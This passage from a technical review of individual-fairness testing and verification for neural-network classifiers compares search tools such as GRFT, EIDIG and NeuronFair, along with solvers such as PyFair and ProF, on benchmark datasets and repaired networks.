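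Realism seems to matter for retraining. Xiao and colleagues retrained networks on the same number of instances from each tool, equal to 30% of the original data, and measured the percentages of random inputs and of real records that were discriminatory. The figures give these percentages before retraining, after retraining with NeuronFair's instances, and after retraining with LIMI's, in that order.

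| Network and attribute | Random inputs | Real records |
|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 7.1, 6.2, 2.5 | 16.3, 13.1, 8.6 |
| Census, age | 10.7, 7.8, 5.9 | 26.9, 25.5, 17.3 |
| Credit, gender | 14.1, 11.7, 11.2 | 15.5, 10.9, 9.3 |
| Credit, age | 42.0, 36.6, 29.6 | 42.2, 35.7, 34.6 |
| Bank, age | 25.8, 24.2, 13.2 | 27.9, 26.4, 17.0 |
| Medical survey, gender | 7.8, 6.7, 3.3 | 11.7, 10.1, 9.7 |

LIMI's instances worked better in every row, with an average accuracy loss below one percentage point. Naturalness may not be the only reason, since LIMI's instances also come from all over the data rather than clustering around a few hundred starting points. NeuronFair's instances cut discrimination on random inputs by about 15% on average, far less than the 87% that Zheng and colleagues reported.

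This kind of retraining teaches a network to ignore the protected column, so it does little about proxies for that column. On Census, the gap in positive predictions between racial groups fell from 0.09 to 0.08 after retraining with LIMI's instances and stayed at 0.09 with NeuronFair's.

Generated instances are least useful for estimating harm to real applicants. In every row of the table, the original network discriminated more often on real records than on random inputs. For race on Census, the rates were 16.3% and 7.1%. An auditor can avoid this underestimate by flipping the protected attribute in real applications. Some of the altered records will still be unrealistic, such as female husbands, and the hand check by Yu and colleagues suggests that an audit using them can get the overall rate roughly right but misidentify many of the people affected.

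## GRFT and PyFair: what gradient search misses

Without using a gradient, LIMI found far more discriminatory instances than the gradient tools. GRFT (Genetic-Random Fairness Testing), by Quan and colleagues, is even simpler. It uses a genetic algorithm to find starting instances, explores around them at random, and can produce thousands of instances a second. But even a fast search can't show that a network has no discriminatory instances left. That requires a proof, which PyFair and a few related tools try to produce.

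### More starting instances, fewer local attempts

ADF and its successors run up to ten rounds on each seed in the global phase, then make 1,000 local attempts around each success. Quan and colleagues varied the number of starting instances while keeping each method's total at 100,000 local attempts. With 200 attempts around each of 500 starting instances, instead of 1,000 around each of 100, EIDIG found 61% more discriminatory instances, ADF 56% more, and NeuronFair 59% more (20,984 instead of 13,232). A likely reason is that a long search around one instance keeps returning to inputs it has already tried.

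The experiment leaves out the computation needed to find the extra starting instances, but the amount is fairly small. ADF succeeded for 429 of 1,000 seeds on Census, so 500 starting instances would take about 1,170 seeds and fewer than 12,000 rounds.

So testers should spread their attempts over more starting instances. ADF can get these by using more seeds, so the global phase doesn't necessarily need a new algorithm. On a dataset as small as German Credit, though, a tool that gets at most one starting instance per seed soon runs out of records.

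### A genetic search for starting instances

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and combines the best ones to make the next population. GRFT scores a candidate x by how much its output changes with the protected attributes:

fitness(x) = Σₖ |f(x) − f(xₖ)|

Here f is the network's output probability, and the xₖ are the versions of x with other protected values. In the earlier savings example, the fitness is 0.11 at savings of 6, 0.20 at 5 and 0.24 at 4, where the man and the woman get different decisions, so raising the fitness leads to the discriminatory instance. But the fitness can mislead the search. A pair with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 scores 0.40 although both people are approved, while a pair at 0.51 and 0.49 scores only 0.02 although only one is approved. GRFT therefore also checks every candidate's labels.

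GRFT picks seeds from clusters of the training data, as ADF does. For each seed, it then works as follows:

1. Make 100 variations of the seed by moving some of its unprotected attributes up or down by as much as 5.
2. Check all 100 for discrimination. If any are discriminatory, save them all and go on to the next seed.
3. Otherwise, keep the fittest candidate and replace the others. For each replacement, draw two groups of three from the fittest tenth of the population and take the best of each group as parents.
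4. Mix the parents' attribute values at random, and sometimes move three unprotected attributes as well.
5. Return to step 2, for up to about ten rounds.

The local phase makes 1,000 attempts around each saved instance. Each attempt changes one random unprotected attribute by 1, saves the result if it is discriminatory, and otherwise undoes the change. Like MAFT, GRFT needs only the network's output probabilities.

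On Census, GRFT found 5,072 starting instances from 1,000 seeds, compared with 526 for EIDIG and 429 for ADF. The genetic part of the algorithm may have contributed little to this. GRFT stops at the first population that contains a discriminatory instance, so it found about five per 100 candidates. The first population consists only of random variations. Zhang and colleagues found 3 to 11 discriminatory instances per 100 random inputs to their Census network, depending on the attribute. If the networks used to test GRFT were similar, most searches would have succeeded before any selection took place. Quan and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and they did not test GRFT without selection.

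### Results on the original networks

Quan and colleagues ran each tool with 1,000 seeds on six-layer networks and averaged ten runs. Each dataset row shows the number of discriminatory instances, averaged over the protected attributes tested and their combinations.

| | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 176,531 | 194,055 | 175,132 | 476,989 |
| Bank Marketing | 236,844 | 257,761 | 198,884 | 138,389 |
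| German Credit | 155,459 | 173,648 | 206,401 | 367,765 |
| COMPAS | 192 | 257 | 117 | 372 |
| LSAC | 164,114 | 127,641 | 113,128 | 545,584 |
| Average of all 16 combinations | 140,958 | 145,420 | 138,038 | 358,843 |
| Average time | 40,573 s | 11,457 s | 33,528 s | 68 s |

In the GRFT paper's table, GRFT found the most instances in all but two cases, although the text says it did so for every dataset and combination of attributes. All three gradient tools found more on Bank Marketing. They also found more on Census when age and race varied together, where GRFT found 285,600 instances and EIDIG found 324,551.

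GRFT finds more instances because it makes many more attempts. On Census, it made about 5.1 million local attempts (1,000 from each of 5,072 starting instances), compared with 526,000 for EIDIG. EIDIG's search is more accurate, finding about 37 distinct instances per 100 attempts compared with about 9 for GRFT, but GRFT makes about ten times as many attempts in less than a hundredth of the time.

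In its own study, NeuronFair found 41% more instances than EIDIG, but in Quan and colleagues' study it found 5% fewer and took almost three times as long. For gender on Census, EIDIG's count was nearly the same in both studies (57,386 and 57,130), while NeuronFair's fell from 122,370 to 22,366. This may be because Zheng and colleagues let NeuronFair search for up to 40 rounds from each seed, whereas Quan and colleagues limited all experiments to ten, although they also say they used each tool's best published settings. NeuronFair succeeded for an average of 866 seeds and EIDIG for 609 in the NeuronFair study, compared with 441 and 434 in Quan and colleagues' study. NeuronFair still did better than EIDIG on German Credit, and it had a small lead for gender on Census when Du and Chen ran both tools.

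Quan and colleagues left DICE out of the main comparison because it was slow. According to *efficiency of grft*, a supplementary page, DICE took an average of 4.9 days per attribute on Census. A second page, *Performance of GRFT across Vanilla and Repaired Models*, reports that DICE found more instances than ADF and EIDIG on Census and Bank Marketing and fewer on COMPAS and LSAC. In its own study, DICE beat ADF in all 21 cases, but each tool had 15 minutes. When the number of seeds is fixed instead of the time, DICE runs a full local search on every input whose scores form many groups, even if all the labels agree.

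A search can find many discriminatory instances even in a model with a near-perfect fairness score, so a large count isn't informative in itself. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) maps the discriminatory regions of classifiers that combine many decision trees, then samples from those regions, which takes about 50 seconds for a million inputs. In a test for age discrimination on one credit model with a fairness score of 0.9996 out of 1, the method found 999,987 instances in 32 seconds, while the best competing search found at most 1,930 in an hour.

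In one comparison on Census, GRFT found 72,729 discriminatory instances that the gradient tools had missed and only 259 that they had also found. But there are so many possible records that any two searches would rarely produce the same ones, so the small overlap doesn't show that GRFT finds a different kind of discrimination.

Quan and colleagues also tried GRFT on a network that detects smiles in photographs, where it found 543 instances in 2,879 seconds. NeuronFair found 87 in 2,640 seconds, and ADF and EIDIG found 16 each. But the team changed a person's gender using the same small pixel perturbations as NeuronFair, so these instances may have little to do with gender.

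### Guidance and speed

To separate the two phases, Quan and colleagues exchanged parts between tools, using 1,000 Census seeds and 100 local attempts around each starting instance.

| Global phase | Local phase | Instances | Time | Instances per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRFT | GRFT (random) | 13,079 | 1.79 s | 7,317 |
| GRFT | EIDIG | 23,039 | 706 s | 33 |
| GRFT | NeuronFair | 19,738 | 2,497 s | 7.9 |
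| EIDIG | GRFT (random) | 2,340 | 22.4 s | 104 |
| NeuronFair | GRFT (random) | 1,944 | 28.6 s | 68 |

Gradients help in the local phase. With the same number of attempts, EIDIG's gradient-guided search found 76% more instances than random steps did, but it took 394 times as long.

GRFT's global phase led to 5.6 times as many instances as EIDIG's when both used random local steps. If each global phase produced as many starting instances as it did in the main Census runs, GRFT would have found 2.6 instances per start and EIDIG 4.4. GRFT's advantage would therefore come from the number of starting instances, not their quality.

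The time difference is much too large to come from computing gradients alone, since backpropagation takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network forwards. Another reason, given on the supplementary page on efficiency, is that GRFT processes its inputs in batches. It can move thousands of instances one step each and run them through the network together, so 100 steps need a few hundred calls to the network instead of hundreds of thousands. The other tools handle one pair at a time, and probably spend most of their time on the overhead of each call.

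Training software routinely computes gradients for whole batches, and each input can then move in its own direction. This weakens the page's claim that batching is difficult when each move depends on the gradients of a pair. A batched version of EIDIG might therefore be both accurate and fast. The comparison also omits MAFT, which Wang and colleagues had already designed to run the changed copies of an input as one batch.

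### What remains in repaired networks

Quan and colleagues also searched networks that had already gone through a repair. The first row covers the original networks. Every figure gives the five datasets equal weight, so the first row differs slightly from the averages above.

| Repair | ADF | EIDIG | NeuronFair | GRFT | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146,628 | 150,672 | 138,732 | 305,820 | 80.4% |
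| Faire | 90,542 | 90,517 | 82,228 | 278,344 | 77.5% |
| CARE | 82,873 | 82,259 | 85,937 | 196,784 | 79.5% |
| RULER, a form of adversarial training | 53,530 | 61,026 | 68,528 | 196,444 | 79.0% |
| Retraining on instances found by EIDIG | 46,161 | 35,179 | 23,984 | 147,134 | 79.9% |
| Training on data with flipped protected attributes | 979 | 840 | 2,011 | 7,217 | 79.1% |
| Quan and colleagues' repair | 386 | 517 | 421 | 2,851 | 79.8% |

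The choice of search strongly affects how effective a repair appears. On average, Faire removed 40% of the discriminatory instances when measured with EIDIG, but only 9% when measured with GRFT. After Faire's repair, GRFT found 93% fewer instances on German Credit but 67% more on LSAC, where EIDIG's count more than doubled.

The two repairs at the bottom of the table worked far better than CARE and Faire, which adjust selected neurons. Neither needs to locate a biased neuron. Quan and colleagues' repair adds the fitness score to the training loss:

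L = classification loss + λ · Σ fitness(x)

The sum runs over training records, and λ is 1. The network therefore learns to give all versions of a person similar probabilities, even when they already get the same label. GRFT found 60.5% fewer instances after this repair than after training on flipped data. But the repair hardly improved on flipping for German Credit, where GRFT found 12,471 instances after the repair and 14,773 after flipping. German Credit has few records, so the penalty may leave much of the input space unconstrained.

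The repair also seems to need a lot of data. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, the same approach used only 100 records for the repair and up to 500 more to preserve accuracy. Afterwards, ADF still found 63% as many instances as before, EIDIG 58%, NeuronFair 37% and GRFT 50%. The networks also differed from those of Quan and colleagues, so the amount of data may not explain the whole difference in results.

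Gradient searches do especially badly on networks that are already reasonably fair. On a network trained on flipped data, ADF found 71 starting instances from 1,000 Census seeds, while EIDIG found 66 and GRFT found 1,439. Quan and colleagues suggest that fairer networks have smoother gradients, which give less guidance. Both members of a pair may also cross the decision boundary at almost the same point, so ADF's whole-number steps carry them across together. GRFT is more likely to land in the narrow gap between the two crossings because it tries 100 scattered candidates at once.

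GRFT found the most instances in 21 of the 28 networks repaired by methods other than Quan and colleagues' own. Four of the seven exceptions were on Bank Marketing.

A count of zero can also mean that a repair has ruined the network. Multitask learning, another repair method, trains a network to do its task while making the protected attribute hard to predict. No tool found any discriminatory instances in the resulting German Credit and COMPAS networks, because those networks gave everyone the same answer. On the other three datasets, ADF found an average of 315,654 instances. Quan and colleagues describe this as 2.24 times the original number, but their original average includes German Credit and COMPAS. For the same three datasets, it is about 1.6 times the original average.

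Finally, they quantised the repaired networks, storing the weights at lower precision so that the networks could run on phones and other small devices. They conclude that more quantisation generally increases discrimination. In the networks trained on flipped data, full quantisation raised GRFT's count in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in six. The increases were largest on German Credit, where the count rose three- to fourfold, but nearly all of that rise occurred at the lowest level of quantisation. Developers should therefore test the version that will run on the device, since it can discriminate more or less than the original.

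### PyFair: following every path through a network

Symbolic Generation approximated a network with a decision tree because a network has no written conditions to read. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) introduced PyFair, which works on the network itself. A neuron that replaces negative values with zero acts like a condition, since it is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The pattern of on and off neurons is the input's path, and along each path the network's score is a linear function of the input.

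PyFair joins two copies of the network. Both receive the same unprotected attributes, but each has its own protected attributes, and the combined network outputs 1 if the two labels differ. An input that makes the output 1 is therefore a discriminatory instance. PyFair searches for such inputs with symbolic execution. It negates one condition at a time on a known path and solves for an input that follows a new path.

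Suppose a loan network has one hidden neuron. The neuron takes a person's savings, from 0 to 9 thousand, adds 2 for men, subtracts 4, and replaces negative values with zero. The network approves anyone for whom the neuron's output is at least 1. With a woman in one copy and a man in the other, there are four possible paths:

| Woman's neuron | Man's neuron | Savings | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
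| Off | Off | 0 to 2 | Both rejected |
| Off | On | 3 or 4 | Woman rejected, man approved |
| On | Off | Impossible | None |
| On | On | 5 to 9 | Both approved |

If a search starts with savings of 0, both neurons are off. The woman's neuron is off when savings are at most 4, and the man's is off when they are at most 2. Negating the man's condition leaves savings above 2 and at most 4. The solver returns 3, and at that value the network approves the man but not the woman.

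If the network did not add 2 for men, both neurons would switch on together. The two mixed paths would be impossible, and both people would get the same decision on the other two paths. PyFair would cover every path without finding a difference, which would prove the network individually fair.

Such a proof requires the solver to represent the decision rule and the permitted inputs exactly. A sigmoid can't be expressed in linear arithmetic, but PyFair can instead check whether the score is positive, which is equivalent to a probability above 0.5. The proof applies to the mathematical network and doesn't cover rounding errors in the running program. If time runs out before PyFair has covered every path, the result is inconclusive.

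The number of paths is the main obstacle. Pairing two copies of the common design with 124 hidden neurons gives 248, which could have up to 2²⁴⁸ (about 10⁷⁴) on-off patterns. Most are impossible, but the solver has to rule them out.

### What PyFair found and proved

Huang and colleagues began with PyCT, the single-network tool that PyFair extends. PyCT takes one person at a time and looks for a value of a protected attribute that changes the decision. It found discriminatory instances in 23 of 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify, an earlier verifier that also uses a constraint solver. However, Fairify was limited to 30 minutes per network, while one of PyCT's successful searches took ten hours.

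Six of the networks had a discrimination rate of 0% in random checks. PyCT found a discriminatory instance in four of these, all for Bank Marketing, after testing between 13 and 590 people. The random checks probably missed these instances because they changed each person's age to only one random value, whereas the solver could search every permitted age.

For an attribute with two values, the solver is a very slow way to check one person. On one German Credit network, PyCT spent 14.5 hours on 1,500 people without finding any discrimination by sex. Flipping each person's sex in the input and rerunning the network would have checked the same people almost immediately. Fairify did find an instance of discrimination by sex in that network.

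PyFair, which can vary several protected attributes at once, found discriminatory instances in 15 of 17 networks. It also found one in each of three Census networks retrained with instances from ADF or EIDIG, taking between four and seven hours on each. Retraining had lowered the sampled discrimination rate from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. At those rates, a few hundred random checks would probably also have shown that the networks still discriminated.

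Random checks can't prove that a network is fair. To test whether PyFair can, Huang and colleagues made five German Credit networks fair by setting every weight from the protected attribute to zero. With a limit of 30 minutes per network, PyFair proved one fair in 40 seconds and another just before the limit, but its results for the other three were inconclusive. These were easy cases in one sense, because anyone who looked at the weights could see that the attribute had no effect. It would be harder and more useful to verify a network that receives a protected attribute and has learned not to act on it.

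### Proving fairness for part of the population

*FairQuant* calculates with ranges of inputs instead of following individual paths. It takes a group of people, works out the range of scores the network could give the men and the range it could give the women, and compares both with the decision threshold. If both ranges lie on the same side, the network is fair to everyone in the group. If they lie on opposite sides, it discriminates against everyone in the group. Otherwise, FairQuant splits the group and tries again.

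In the paper's example, a hiring network receives an applicant's interview score (1 to 5), gender, and years of experience (0 to 5), which makes 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. FairQuant first analyzes all 30 pairs together, but the result is inconclusive. It then separates the applicants with scores of 4 or 5 and proves the network fair for their 12 pairs. After another split, it proves the same for the six pairs with a score of 3. The network is therefore fair for at least 18 of the 30 pairs, or 60%, although it discriminates in some of the others.

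The calculated ranges can be wider than the true ones. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with two hidden neurons that can each reach 14, but never for the same input. Treating them as independent gives a minimum score of −1.8, while the true minimum is −0.6. Splitting the inputs into smaller groups narrows the ranges but requires more computation. *FairQuant* reports that its method often finishes in seconds, while Fairify could certify only networks with at most 100 neurons.

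### Proofs for more than two score groups

HyFair, the tool by Akash and colleagues, tries to prove a network fair before it searches for people with many score groups. It writes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether the neuron is on. The solver then looks for the largest possible difference between the two outputs. If that difference is at most 0.05, the network passes and HyFair does not need to search for larger numbers of groups.

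Akash and colleagues tested HyFair on 20 networks, and it found more counterexamples than Fairify in 17 of them. On one Census network, HyFair took half a second on average to find its first counterexample, compared with 82 seconds for Fairify.

Proving directly that there are no more than k groups would take k + 1 copies of the network, which soon requires too much computation. HyFair therefore doesn't prove that the number of groups it finds is the maximum. When its random search finds 19 groups for a Census network, the true maximum could be 20.

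A certified network can still produce discriminatory instances in the usual sense, because two scores within the 0.05 tolerance of each other can fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold.

Akash and colleagues count two Bank Marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as certified, but Huang and colleagues list discriminatory instances for both, and so does the HyFair paper's own column for Fairify. The BM4 instances may be consistent with the certificate, because the score groups have fixed edges and two almost identical scores can fall on either side of an edge. But Fairify's inputs for BM7 reached about five groups on average, which requires scores that differ by at least 0.15. The solver had only 100 seconds per query, so it may have run out of time on BM7 without proving anything.

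### Building the proof into the network

A developer can also make a proof part of training or repair. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts training from networks that Fairify has proved individually fair for the whole input space. These starting networks are less accurate but quick to verify.

ProF, the tool in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, repairs an existing network in two steps. First, for each of 100 training records, it calculates the range of activations in the last hidden layer over all versions of that person, and trains the network to narrow those ranges. Second, it uses a mixed-integer programme to find the smallest change to the output weights that puts all versions of each person on the same side of the decision threshold.

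ProF guarantees that each of those 100 people gets the same decision as their counterfactuals. CARE left 3.3% of the 100 with at least one counterfactual that got a different decision. ProF's guarantee doesn't extend beyond the repair set, but it still reduced the share of discriminatory instances from 10.6% to 0.4% on the full datasets and from 4.8% to 0.3% on random inputs. The repair took 18 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points.

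ProF's repair looked less effective under searches that targeted the remaining discriminatory instances than under random sampling. EIDIG still found 12% as many instances as before the repair, and GRFT found 16%. For race on Census, GRFT found 74% as many, although their share among random inputs had fallen from 0.53% to 0.30%.
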